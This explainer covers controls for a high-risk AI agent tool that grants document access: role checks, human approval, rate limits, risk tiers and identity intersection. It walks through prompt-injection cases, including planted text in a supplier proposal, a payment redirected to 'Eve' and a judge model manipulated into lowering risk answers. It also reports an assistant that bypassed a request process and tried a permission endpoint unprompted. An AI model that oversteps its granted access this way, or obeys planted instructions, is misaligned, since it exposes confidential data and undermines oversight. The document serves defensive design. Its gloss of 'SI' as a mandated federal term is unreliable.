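# Restricting high-risk tools in AI agents by role, approval and rate limit

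## What the checks protect and how they fit together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. The tools are ordinary software functions connected to it, such as those that look up a calendar, send an email or share a document. A mistake with most tools does little harm, but a few can do serious or lasting harm in one call. Organisations can restrict those few with methods they already use on their own staff, by reserving the tool for certain roles, requiring a second person to approve its use, and capping how often anyone can use it. The clearest case is a tool that gives someone access to a document, since one wrong call can expose a confidential file to the wrong person.

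Such a call can happen without an attacker. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, gave an example in November 2026 in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, without being told to, the assistant skipped the request and tried the permission endpoint, the address where an application accepts changes to who may see what. Vuppala does not report whether the change went through, but that hardly matters for the design, because an ordinary remark was enough to prompt the attempt.

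### What happens in a tool call

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of functions and the arguments each one takes. When the model's output contains a request for one of them in the agreed format, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. One such request, for a named function with stated arguments, is a tool call. The model then produces more text, perhaps with another call in it, and the loop continues until the task ends. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from a US government cybersecurity centre, defines agents by this independence: they decide and act with limited human supervision. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

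The loop is vulnerable because the user's request and the contents of whatever the agent opens reach the model as one stream of text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", in which the system fails to separate commands from material it should only process and so treats untrusted content as a command. Exploiting this with planted text is called prompt injection. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user wants a summary of one email. If the agent can also send, forward and delete mail, and the email comes from an attacker, only the model's willingness to refuse prevents the planted text from triggering those tools.

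A remark about a deadline and a planted instruction can therefore lead to the same call. Vuppala concludes that the endpoint should refuse that call whatever prompted it, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning. This makes the job easier because a server can check who sent a request and what it would change, but can't reliably work out why a model produced it. The check usually runs on a gateway, a server that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse the call.

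### Older ideas behind the checks

Computer security had this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write to files in a directory called SYSX because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the company's billing information.

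Hardy argued that the compiler got some of its authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence over the directory, and had no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. Blocking the billing file by name would have been a poor fix, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one was added. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies one file and carries permission to write to it. A user who lacked permission for the billing file would have had no such token to pass to the compiler.

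The title of his paper has become the name for any program with real authority that someone without it can steer. An agent running under a shared administrator account fits the description closely. It follows instructions from whoever is typing, or from whatever it has just read, and acts with the account's authority. Vuppala calls the shared account the fast way to make a demonstration work, but notes that the log later shows a service account, with no record of who wanted the change or whether anyone approved it. Iyer and Babu think agents are inherently confused deputies. That seems right for any agent that has more authority than its user and reads text from strangers.

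NIST, the US standards institute, published ten design principles for agent identity on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, stopping a confused deputy requires a combination of several, including explicit delegation, least privilege, and separating what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try.

The principle of least privilege goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which states that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. Saltzer and Schroeder also call for "complete mediation", a check on every access to every object, which supports the use of a gateway that no tool call can bypass. They offered these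 principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

Their glossary also defines "propagation", in which someone who has access authorises another person, as an access-granting tool does. Propagation complicates even simple questions. They wrote that to find out whether O'Hara can reach file X, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara could change the file's access settings, then whether O'Hara could change who may change them.

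Role-based access control is the usual way to apply least privilege to thousands of people at once. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave it a standard form. There is a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P. One relation, PA, pairs permissions with roles, and another, UA, pairs users with roles. Nobody receives a permission directly. A user opens a session s and activates some of the roles that UA gives that user, and the session then has

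permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }

A session need not activate every role, so an administrator can leave the powerful one inactive until a task requires it. "Role-Based Access Control Models" treats users as human beings for simplicity, but says the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents".

They also built in separation of duties, the principle that a sensitive task should require two people in different roles. In their example, issuing a cheque takes both an accounting clerk and an account manager. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier made the same point with a lock that needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

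Sandhu and colleagues acknowledged three limits of their model. It does not govern sequences of steps, such as the path from a purchase requisition to a purchase order, and they expected other controls to be added on top of it for that. A careless security officer can configure roles that violate least privilege. Separation of duties fails if one person holds two user identities.

### An invented company

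The worked numbers belong to an invented company. It has 2,000 employees, four IT administrators and one organisation owner, the account with final authority over the whole workspace. Its agent can call this tool:

`grant_document_access(document, recipient, level, expiry)`

The tool's arguments specify the document, who gets access to it, whether that person may read or edit it, and when the access expires. The company puts the tool in its highest risk tier and sets three conditions on its use. Only an IT administrator or the document's owner may call it. A second person, the approver, must agree before the call runs. Each requester, the person for whom the agent makes the call, is limited to a burst of 5 calls, and this allowance refills at 10 calls an hour.

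Suppose Marta, one of the four administrators, asks the agent to give an outside auditor read access to a supplier contract until Friday. The agent produces the call, and the gateway takes it through these steps in order: identity, role, object, approval, rate limit, execution, log. The first three are automatic and take almost no time, so they come before approval to spare people from reading requests that a rule would refuse.

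### One call through the checks

The identity check has to establish which agent sent the call and which person it acts for. If the agent borrows Marta's login, the check identifies only Marta. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* (October 2026) explains that the log may then show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent did it. Existing standards can carry both identities. Vuppala points to OAuth Token Exchange, which lets an agent act on a person's behalf while the application still sees both identities, and to Rich Authorization Requests, which let a call request one action on one resource. Rich Authorization Requests are a modest step towards Hardy's capability. A valid sign-in still establishes only that the session is Marta's. It can't show that she wanted this particular grant, or that she is the one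 using the session, since someone may have stolen it.

Next, the gateway looks up her role. In the notation above, the company has put the pair (`grant_document_access`, IT administrator) into PA and listed four people under that role in UA. If a fifth administrator joins, only UA changes. The gateway has to check the company's own directory. It can't rely on an agent's statement that its requester is an administrator, because the model may have picked that up from a document.

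Iyer and Babu tested how much depends on this. Their method hides a high-risk tool from the agent until certain authorisation facts are on record, and only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user, may write those facts. On their own benchmark, this eliminated injected calls to the tools the attacker was targeting, but the defence failed when they let the planted text forge the facts. Any role check, however carefully written, likewise depends on facts that an attacker can't forge. Even a role check that works perfectly establishes only that Marta may make grants of this kind, not that this grant is wise.

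The object check examines the arguments, confirming that the contract exists, that "the auditor" resolves to one account, and that the level and expiry fall within policy. It also determines whether a requester who is not an administrator has the required role, because a person may own one document but not another. In Vuppala's design, the agent searches a catalogue that shows only what the requester may discover, asks when two items match, and then uses system identifiers, which stay the same when a display name changes. None of these measures can detect sensitive content in the contract, such as salary data that a colleague pasted into its appendix last week.

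Then the call waits for a person to approve it. The 1975 glossary has a term for this too, "prescript", meaning a rule that must be followed before access is allowed, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. This is the only step where anyone considers whether the auditor should see the contract.

Marta's own confirmation does not count as the approval. In Vuppala's design, the requester confirms exactly what the agent will submit, and a designated approver decides separately. He adds that the record means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. For higher-risk requests, he wants a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap. The system can establish that a second authorised account agreed to these arguments, but not whether the person behind that account read them. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity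 as foundation for agentic AI* reports that NIST warned in August 2026 against overusing human approvals, partly because people who must approve all day get tired.

The rate limit counts Marta's calls and holds back any beyond her allowance, regardless of their merits. A disastrous grant within that allowance passes as easily as a harmless one, so the limit only restricts how many bad grants can follow the first. Because it applies after approval, it caps the grants that take effect but not the requests an agent can send to the approver. Preventing an agent from flooding the approver would take a separate limit on submissions.

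Hours may pass before execution, and facts can change in that time. For this reason, Saltzer and Schroeder were already suspicious of systems that remember the result of an authority check. In Vuppala's version, a separate provisioning service makes the change with a credential that the agent never sees. The service takes the account, resource and level from the approved record, not from the agent, and rechecks that the requester is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over that resource. Afterwards, the agent tests what the recipient can open, because a missing licence can block access despite the permission. This step can confirm that the auditor has access, but it cannot undo what the auditor has read by Friday.

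Logging comes last in the sequence, but calls that fail at any earlier point should be logged too. Each entry should record the agent, requester, approver, arguments and outcome, and be kept in a separate store that the agent cannot edit. By itself, a log only helps people find harmful calls after they happen. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of protection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet, where a thief can take the papers but the owner will find the damage. They doubted that this would work well in computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage. The separate store addresses that doubt, provided somebody reads the log.

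In Vuppala's case, a salesperson asks the agent for a contract whose owner is away, and the agent calls the tool directly to help. At this company, the call would fail the role check. The salesperson's identity is genuine, but they are neither an administrator nor the document's owner, so the gateway would refuse the call and log the attempt. The agent could still file a normal request, or offer a backup approver if the company has named one.

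Marta might instead ask the agent to summarise a supplier's proposal that contains planted text telling the agent to share the contract with an outside address. The resulting call passes all three automatic checks, because her session is valid, her administrator role allows the sharing, and the contract exists. That leaves the approver to notice an unfamiliar recipient on a request that nobody at the company made. If the approver agrees, the grant runs unless Marta has already used up her allowance under the rate limit. Every check will have worked as designed, so this is part of the system's residual risk. Iyer and Babu list the same gap in their own method, which does not prevent misuse of a tool after legitimate authorisation, or bad arguments to a tool the agent may use.

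## Sorting tools by risk, and why access grants rank at the top

The invented company put `grant_document_access` in its highest risk tier, which requires the role check, the approver and the rate limit. A tool placed in too low a tier loses those protections without anyone noticing, so the company needs written tests that two people would answer the same way for the same tool. Four tests are enough: whether anyone can undo the call, how many people or records it can affect, how sensitive those records are, and whether the call changes who may act later.

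### The four tests

*L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own software, sorts tool effects into four grades by how fully they can be undone. A read-only effect changes nothing. If an effect is reversible, the system can restore what was there before. If it is "agent-reversible", the system can restore the agent's own state, but the result may already have reached the outside world. Any other effect is irreversible. A tool with several effects takes the worst grade among them.

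A tool call's blast radius is the number of people or records it can affect. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, sorts calls into tiers R0 to R3 by reversibility and blast radius. It rates each call rather than each tool, because the same function can delete only the records that match a filter or delete everything.

The person sorting a tool can't inspect every document it might touch, so they have to judge its sensitivity by the most sensitive document it can reach. At the company, the documents within reach include salary data.

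Published schemes mostly leave out the fourth test. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) comes closest to including it. It sorts 968 tools by keyword, and the 21 in its high tier include some that register users or change passwords. Those tools are in the tier because they handle authentication, and the tier also includes tools that send email or run shell commands. A tool that changes permissions could easily be placed in a lower tier if its name doesn't match the right keywords.

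The company ranks each tool by its worst answer, because in a sum of scores many minor risks can outweigh a serious one. For example, *Recursive Governance* (2026), which scores whole agents, gives an internal read-only tool a weight of 0.5 and an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer, a weight of 5. If these weights were simply added, an agent with 24 read-only lookup tools would score 12 and outrank an agent whose only tool sends wire transfers. Under the company's rule, a tool ranks at least high if nobody can fully undo its effects, and critical if one call can expose or destroy thousands of records or change who may act later.

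| Tool | Can anyone undo it? | Reach of one call | Most sensitive content | Changes who may act later? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a calendar | Nothing to undo | One calendar | Meeting titles | No | Low |
| Save a draft email | Yes | One draft | The user's own text | No | Medium |
| Send an email outside the company | No | Its recipients | One attachment | No | High |
| `grant_document_access` | The permission, but not the copies | Thousands of files | Salary data | Yes | Critical |

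### Why a grant outranks an email

Revoking a grant removes an entry from a list of permissions, but it doesn't delete copies the recipient has already downloaded. In *L3M*'s terms, the grant is therefore agent-reversible at best. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when a harm is irreversible and greater than the organisation is willing to bear, detecting or trying to reverse it later isn't enough. The control has to come before the act, so either the agent must be unable to hold the permission, or the act must go through a separate path outside the agent with its own authorisation.

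An email with an attachment is just as hard to recall, but an access grant is riskier, partly because it can expose more files to more people. In most document systems, files inherit the permissions of the folder that holds them, so one call on a folder of 3,000 files exposes all of them and any saved there later. A grant to a group also covers people who join later, and a public link works for anyone who has the address.

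A bad grant also lets an attacker pass later permission checks, whereas a leaked attachment leaves permissions unchanged. Whenever the recipient, or an agent acting for them, opens the file, the gateway allows the request because the permission is valid. Many systems also let someone with edit access share the file further.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* ranks sharing lower. It puts a view-only share with an outsider in R2, together with sending an external email and moving a meeting, though its tiers are research annotations, not a security standard. That seems reasonable for one view-only file, but `grant_document_access` also accepts folders and edit rights, and the company has to sort the tool by the worst call its arguments allow. If this sends too many trivial shares to the approver, the better fix is to add a second tool that can only share one non-confidential file with a colleague, and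 to put that tool in a lower tier.

### Whether a right can leak

Ideally, the company would apply the fourth test by working out everything a grant could lead to. Saltzer and Schroeder hinted at how long this chain of consequences can get with their question about O'Hara and file X. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general method can work out the whole chain.

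They modelled a permission system as a table. Each row is a subject (a user or program), each column is an object, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A finite list of commands can change the table. A command first checks that certain rights are present and then performs primitive operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. One of their examples is, in effect, an access grant:

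```
command confer_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A command leaks a right *r* if it enters *r* into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is unsafe for *r* if some sequence of commands leads to such a leak. The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether the table is safe for *r*. The proof uses commands that make the table imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer, so that *r* leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that decided safety could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which Turing had shown no algorithm can do.

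This rules out a single method for all systems, but it is still possible to analyse some of them. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single primitive operation. `confer_read` meets that condition, but an ordinary shared drive doesn't meet it, because creating a document and becoming its owner takes two operations. If nobody can create new subjects or objects, the table has finitely many states and a search must end, although they showed that this case is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

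A leak in their sense can be deliberate, as Marta's grant to the auditor was. They suggested removing trusted subjects from the table before asking the question, so that the answer covers only what untrustworthy subjects could cause. With agents, it is hard to know which subjects to remove. The company trusts Marta, but planted text can steer an agent that acts with her rights.

For tiering, the fourth test should be only whether a call can change the permission table at all. Anyone can determine that from the tool's specification.

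### Labels fixed in advance

The company could assign each tool a tier once, or have the gateway score every call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a defence that gives each tool five fixed labels before the agent runs. Three describe the operation's target (local, external or physical), action (read, write or execute) and sensitivity (low, moderate or high). The other two record whether the result may contain personal data and whether it may contain planted text.

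SEAgent then tracks how information flows from one tool to the next. Its main rule blocks any write or execute call of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered external text has flowed into that call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent.

The rule also wrongly blocked two harmless tasks, the only such errors in the whole test, which made up 5.13% of the harmless tasks that needed three or more tools. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to save a health record or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove these false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let in the kind of text the rule is meant to stop.

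The accuracy of the labels also depends on the people or models that assign them. Ji and colleagues compared human labels for 80 tools with those of OpenAI's o1 model, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 1 for the target label but only 0.767 for sensitivity, the label closest to a risk tier. For example, o1 rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while the humans rated it moderate because it could help with phishing.

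Even when humans and the model agree on a rating, it can miss a tool's risk. Both rated a tool that grants guests access through a smart lock as high sensitivity, but rated one that changes who can see a note as only moderate. None of the five labels records whether a tool changes permissions. This made no difference under SEAgent's own rule, which treats moderate and high the same, but a company that required approval only at the top level would let the note-sharing tool run without approval.

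Ji and colleagues did not base the labels on a call's arguments because an attacker may control them. Their policy language can match text in arguments, but the labels do not distinguish one file from a folder, or the right recipient from the wrong one. In one of their attacks, a homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker adds text to the message claiming that the ID is a different one. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text, ran the right tools in the right order but gave the attacker access. A rule based only on labels would have to admit both the daughter and the attacker or refuse both.

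### Scores computed for each call

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, score each call as it arrives. Their system runs inside work-order software for businesses with several brands and stores. Each of its 85 tools has a registered level, which they encode as low = 0, medium = 1, high = 2 and critical = 3. The system then adjusts that level to the circumstances:

final risk = clamp(registered level + adjustments, 0, 3)

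The clamp changes any score outside the range to the nearest limit. A call gains one point for each of these conditions: it affects more than 10 entities, crosses into another brand, overwrites published content, processes more than 5 items as a batch, or has no undo path. It loses one point if it affects exactly one entity, and another if it stays within the requester's own store. Calls that score 2 or more wait for approval, and the rest run immediately.

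Suppose the company adopts this formula, registers `grant_document_access` as critical, and treats each department as a store. Marta's agent then makes three grants: one file to a colleague in the same department, a folder of 3,000 files to that colleague, and a public link to one file. The scores depend heavily on how an engineer interprets the conditions.

| Grant | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
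|---|---|---|
| One file to a colleague | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, runs at once | 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, needs approval |
| Folder of 3,000 files | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, runs at once | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 5, clamped to 3, needs approval |
| Public link to one file | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, runs at once | 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, needs approval |

Under a lenient reading, a folder is one entity, a grant has an undo path because someone can revoke it, and a public link stays within the department because the file does. Under a strict reading, the files inside the folder are counted, disclosure is irreversible, and a link that strangers can open doesn't get the own-store discount. Neither reading is obviously wrong, since no condition in the formula mentions the audience or a change in permissions. Pan and Hou block every operation that crosses from one customer's workspace to another's, whatever its score, but a public link might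 not trigger that rule because it names no other customer.

So the two discounts can take a critical tool from 3 to 1 and past the approver. Only the point for irreversibility would stop them, and that depends on somebody deciding that a revocable grant is irreversible. The clamp is no help because its lower end is 0. What is missing is a floor:

final risk = max(floor, clamp(registered level + adjustments, 0, 3))

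Any tool that can change permissions needs a floor of at least 2 to guarantee approval. The company should set the floor at 3, because its role check and rate limit also depend on the tool being in the top tier. The floor also defeats an attacker who shares a folder's files one at a time so that every call gets both discounts.

Pan and Hou may already have a safeguard of this kind. Each tool's registration includes a separate flag for required approval, but they don't explain how it interacts with the formula. Twenty tools require approval while only 17 have a high registered level, which suggests that the flag requires approval for some tools whose level alone would not. None of the 85 tools is registered as critical, so none could have fallen from 3 to 1 in their deployment. But a high-risk tool needs only one discount to skip approval. Their list includes `user.role.assign`, which changes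 what a person may do. Giving a role to one user affects one entity, so without the flag or an added point the formula would let the tool run without approval.

Over four weeks and 1,247 calls that changed something, Pan and Hou counted 23 unnecessary escalations, or 1.84%. Their results are inconclusive because they don't report how many calls should have gone to an approver but didn't, which is the error that matters here. In the false alarm they describe, a headquarters manager's query across brands received an extra point because the manager's new role lacked the flag that waives that point. The waiver is convenient, but it gives lower scores to the accounts that can do the most damage.

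Scoring each call is still useful, because a grant of 3,000 files deserves more scrutiny than a grant of one. Attackers may control the call's arguments, but the gateway can partly address this by checking the document system for how many files a folder holds and whether the recipient is an outsider. If the fixed tier sets the minimum and the score can only raise it, a scoring mistake may waste some of the approver's time but won't remove the approval requirement.

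### Letting a model judge the risk

Labels and formulas both require someone to anticipate what a tool might do. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes giving part of that work to a language model. In task-based access control (TBAC), permissions belong to a task and expire when it ends.

The agent submits its goal to a judge model, which also receives a list of tools with risk scores the organisation set in advance. The judge drafts the permissions the task needs and calculates a composite risk. The paper suggests using the highest score among the chosen tools. The judge then estimates its own uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. A person reviews the request if the risk exceeds 8.0 or the uncertainty exceeds 0.6. Otherwise, the request goes ahead.

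In Fleming and colleagues' first example, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a backup. The firewall tool scores 9.5 and the restore tool 7.0, so the composite is 9.5. With an uncertainty of 0.75, the request exceeds both thresholds. In the second, an agent counts new sales leads and posts the total to a chat channel. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty 0.10, so nobody reviews it. These numbers are illustrative. Fleming and colleagues ran no experiments and leave calibrating the uncertainty estimate to future work.

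Joining the thresholds with "or" is sensible, because a high risk score then sends a call to a person even when the judge is confident. If the company gave its grant tool a 9, every grant would go to a person. With a 7, a grant would go to a person only if the uncertainty estimate was high enough, so a judge that was confidently wrong about a public link would let it through. The folder and the single file would also get the same risk score, since scores are assigned to tools. There is no good reason to have a model calculate the maximum of a few numbers when ordinary code can do it without exposure to planted text. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent could word its task to manipulate the judge, but they leave the defence for later.

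Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, give the model a smaller job and test the result. For each proposed call, a model answers five questions by choosing from fixed values:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear, ambiguous or incomprehensible?
- Is the risk high or low?
- Does the tool serve the goal directly, as a prerequisite, as an optional extra, or not at all?
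- Do the arguments match the request?

An ordered list of rules, the same for every task, maps the answers to a verdict and denies any combination it does not cover. In the running example, Alice asks her agent to return $1,500 to Bob, but a note planted in her transaction list tells it to pay Eve. The money-sending tool serves Alice's goal, so a rule that checked only the tool would allow the payment. But Alice never mentioned Eve, so the arguments don't match her request and the gate refuses the call. Fixed labels could not make this distinction in the front door example.

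MetaPermit cut the attack success rate from 26.49% to zero across 7,545 attack cases, with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B as both agent and judge, but the share of user tasks the agent completed also fell, from 62.37% to 50.13%. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.50% of attacks still succeeded, so the protection depends partly on the model that answers the questions.

Ma and colleagues also replaced the five answers with a direct verdict from the same model, permit or deny, on matched samples of cases.

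| Model | Method | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Five typed answers | 0.20% | 45.66% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Direct verdict | 0.61% | 41.96% |
| Qwen3-235B | Five typed answers | 0.00% | 29.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Direct verdict | 0.25% | 12.75% |

The typed answers did better on every measure, though the differences in attack success are small. Some of the gain may come from the prompts. Only the printed prompt for typed answers includes a long warning that tool results are untrusted and may contain planted instructions, although Ma and colleagues describe the output format as the only difference between the two methods.

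In another experiment, Ma and colleagues took 95 malicious calls and added text that revealed the five questions and told the model which answers would get the call through. The text changed the risk answer from high to low in 16.8% of the calls (about 16). It never changed the answers about whether the tool and arguments matched the request, and the rules denied all 95 calls. With no failures in 95 attempts, the true failure rate could still be around 3%. Risk was the easiest answer to manipulate. If the company had used it to decide which calls to send for approval, about one malicious call in six would never have reached the approver.

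Two other answers, on whether the user wants an action and how clear the goal is, changed in a total of three cases. Ma and colleagues say that retrieved content cannot affect these answers because they depend only on the user's request. But all five answers come from one prompt that also contains the earlier tool results, so those results could have influenced them. Random variation could also explain so few changes.

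When Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each with identical inputs, the final verdict was the same in every run for 42% of the queries, against 32% for the direct verdict. Fixed rules made verdicts more consistent, but the final verdict still varied for more than half of the queries. A tier that varied this much would be useless, because an agent could retry a refused call until it passed.

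This kind of check could still catch the call triggered by the planted text in the supplier's proposal. Marta asked only for a summary, so neither the tool nor the recipient matches her request, and MetaPermit's rules should refuse the call before it reaches the approver. But the same rules allow a call at any level of risk if the request is clear, the tool is necessary and the arguments match. Someone using Marta's stolen session could type a request that meets all three conditions. The company can use the model's answers as an extra reason to refuse a call, but the tool's tier has to determine whether the call needs approval, and no model can lower that tier.

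## Deciding whose role counts

Only certain roles may use a critical-risk tool, so the gateway has to check a role before it allows a call. When a user clicks a share button, the gateway checks that user's role. When an agent makes the call, the gateway could check the role of the person who asked, the agent, or the account the agent signs in with, and these roles may differ.

### Three identities on one call

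The requester's identity shows which person the agent is making the call for. The agent's own identity shows which program is making it, much as a staff number identifies an employee. A shared service account shows neither, because somebody sets it up once with enough permissions for every job, and any number of people and agents then use it.

Suppose Jonas, a salesperson, wants to read Priya's supplier contract while she is away. The developers connected the agent through a shared account, `agent-admin`, and added that account to the list of IT administrators so that nothing would fail during a demonstration. When Jonas asks for access, the agent calls `grant_document_access` with him as the recipient. All three automatic checks pass because the account is valid and has the administrator role, the contract exists, and the expiry is within policy. Jonas would have failed the role check under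 his own name, but the call doesn't list him as the requester. The approver sees a request that seems to come from the IT department and has little reason to refuse it. This arrangement lets any of the 2,000 employees request any of the workspace's 400,000 documents with an administrator's authority.

The shared account weakens the approval in another way. The company requires the approver and the requester to be different people. If Marta makes a request through `agent-admin` and approves it under her own name, the gateway compares the two account names, finds that they differ, and runs the call.

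If the agent used Jonas's login, he couldn't get the contract, because his login carries only his rights. But the agent would then have all of those rights for every task, and the log wouldn't clearly show whether Jonas or the agent had acted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, reports that people commonly give agents their credentials like this. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the user or system that operates it.

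Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests deciding whose role counts by first asking whether the work is for the whole business or one person in it (*The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Help Net Security, 2026). An agent that sorts support tickets works across every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee, so it runs under its own identity. It may read the queue but change only routing and labels. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for one engineer, so each request carries the engineer's identity alongside the agent's.

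One agent may need both arrangements. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that alternate between working independently and acting for a user. At the invented company, the agent removes expired grants every night. No particular person asks for this, so the job can run under the agent's own identity. A new grant always has a requester, so the gateway should refuse any call to `grant_document_access` that doesn't identify one.

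In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft describe a system that controls agents on a cloud provider's network and applies the stricter arrangement to all of them. Each operation carries a "compound identity", made up of a token from the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and details of the occasion, such as the incident that prompted it, so no agent acts on its own authority. The person needs an active session, which causes trouble when an agent has to handle an incident after hours. Thakker's division avoids that problem for routine jobs. For a tool that can expose the whole workspace, waiting until a person is available seems reasonable.

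### The intersection rule

Once a call carries two identities, the gateway needs a rule for combining them. Thakker's is that the agent may do only what both it and the person may do. If P(x) is the set of calls that x may make, including their arguments, then

allowed(agent, requester) = P(agent) ∩ P(requester)

P(agent) doesn't depend on who is asking, so the company can write it once. Suppose the company lets the agent share any document except the 1,000 in the board's folder, for at most 30 days. P(requester) depends on the person's role and the documents they own. The table applies the rule to requests to share a document for 30 days or less.

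| Requester | Document | May the requester share it? | May the agent share it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas, employee | Supplier contract, owned by Priya | No | Yes | Refused |
| Priya, document owner | Supplier contract | Yes | Yes | Goes to the approver |
| Priya, document owner | Her budget in the board's folder | Yes | No | Refused |
| Marta, IT administrator | Supplier contract | Yes | Yes | Goes to the approver |
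| Marta, IT administrator | Board minutes | Yes | No | Refused |

Jonas can't use the agent to do anything he couldn't do himself, and Marta's broad access doesn't expand what the agent can do. Priya can still share her budget by hand, since the rule limits only the agent. If she owns 200 documents and five are in the board's folder, she can share the other 195 through the agent, while Marta can share 399,000.

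Marta's figure exposes a weakness in the rule, which is that two large sets can have a large intersection. FedScoop argues that an agent need not inherit all of an employee's authority, and gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can reach several document stores. An agent that summarises documents from one of them may need only read access to a specific dataset. Malik and colleagues accordingly intersect three sets, with the third depending on the occasion:

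allowed = P(agent) ∩ P(requester) ∩ P(task)

In their system, the third set, P(task), might permit an operation only during an active incident and on no more than ten devices. At the company, if Marta asked for a summary of the supplier's proposal, P(task) would contain permission to read one file but not to grant access, so the call triggered by the planted text would fail before it reached the approver. This works only if Marta's own confirmation, or ordinary code acting on it, fixes P(task) before the agent opens the proposal. If a model worked out the task afterwards, it could include the attacker's instruction.

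### What each privileged role covers

The table treats Priya and Marta alike when they share the contract, but their authority comes from different sources. Priya's depends on her relation to each document. She can share the contract because she owns it, but she may have no more rights than Jonas over the next document in the folder. Marta's authority comes from her job and covers every document.

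The organisation owner can decide who holds each role, which tools each role may use, and how high the rate limits are. At this company, the owner is not on the list of people who may call `grant_document_access`. This restriction is weak because the owner could join the administrator role and make the call a minute later. Counting the documents that each role can share therefore understates the owner's power.

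Under the intersection rule, if the company leaves every tool that changes roles, tiers or limits out of P(agent), nobody can change those settings through the agent, even by planting text in something the owner asks it to read. Thakker's policy for coding agents similarly bars an agent from raising its own privileges or changing its own policy. Malik and colleagues also bar agents from starting the multi-person approval that production changes require. Leaving these tools out barely inconveniences the organisation owner, since changes to roles are rare and the owner can make them in the administration console.

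It is less obvious whether IT administrators should be able to share content at all. They mostly create and close accounts, reset passwords and assign licences. None of that involves deciding who should read a supplier contract, and Priya can judge far better than Marta whether the auditor needs it.

The best argument for the wider right is that document owners leave, and somebody has to be able to share their documents afterwards. Suppose a tenth of the company's 2,000 employees leave each year and the average employee owns 200 documents. Then 40,000 documents lose their owner each year. But the company could transfer each leaver's documents to their manager, which would mean 200 transfers a year, or about four a week. The manager would then decide, as the new owner, whether to share them, so nobody would need standing authority over all 400,000 documents.

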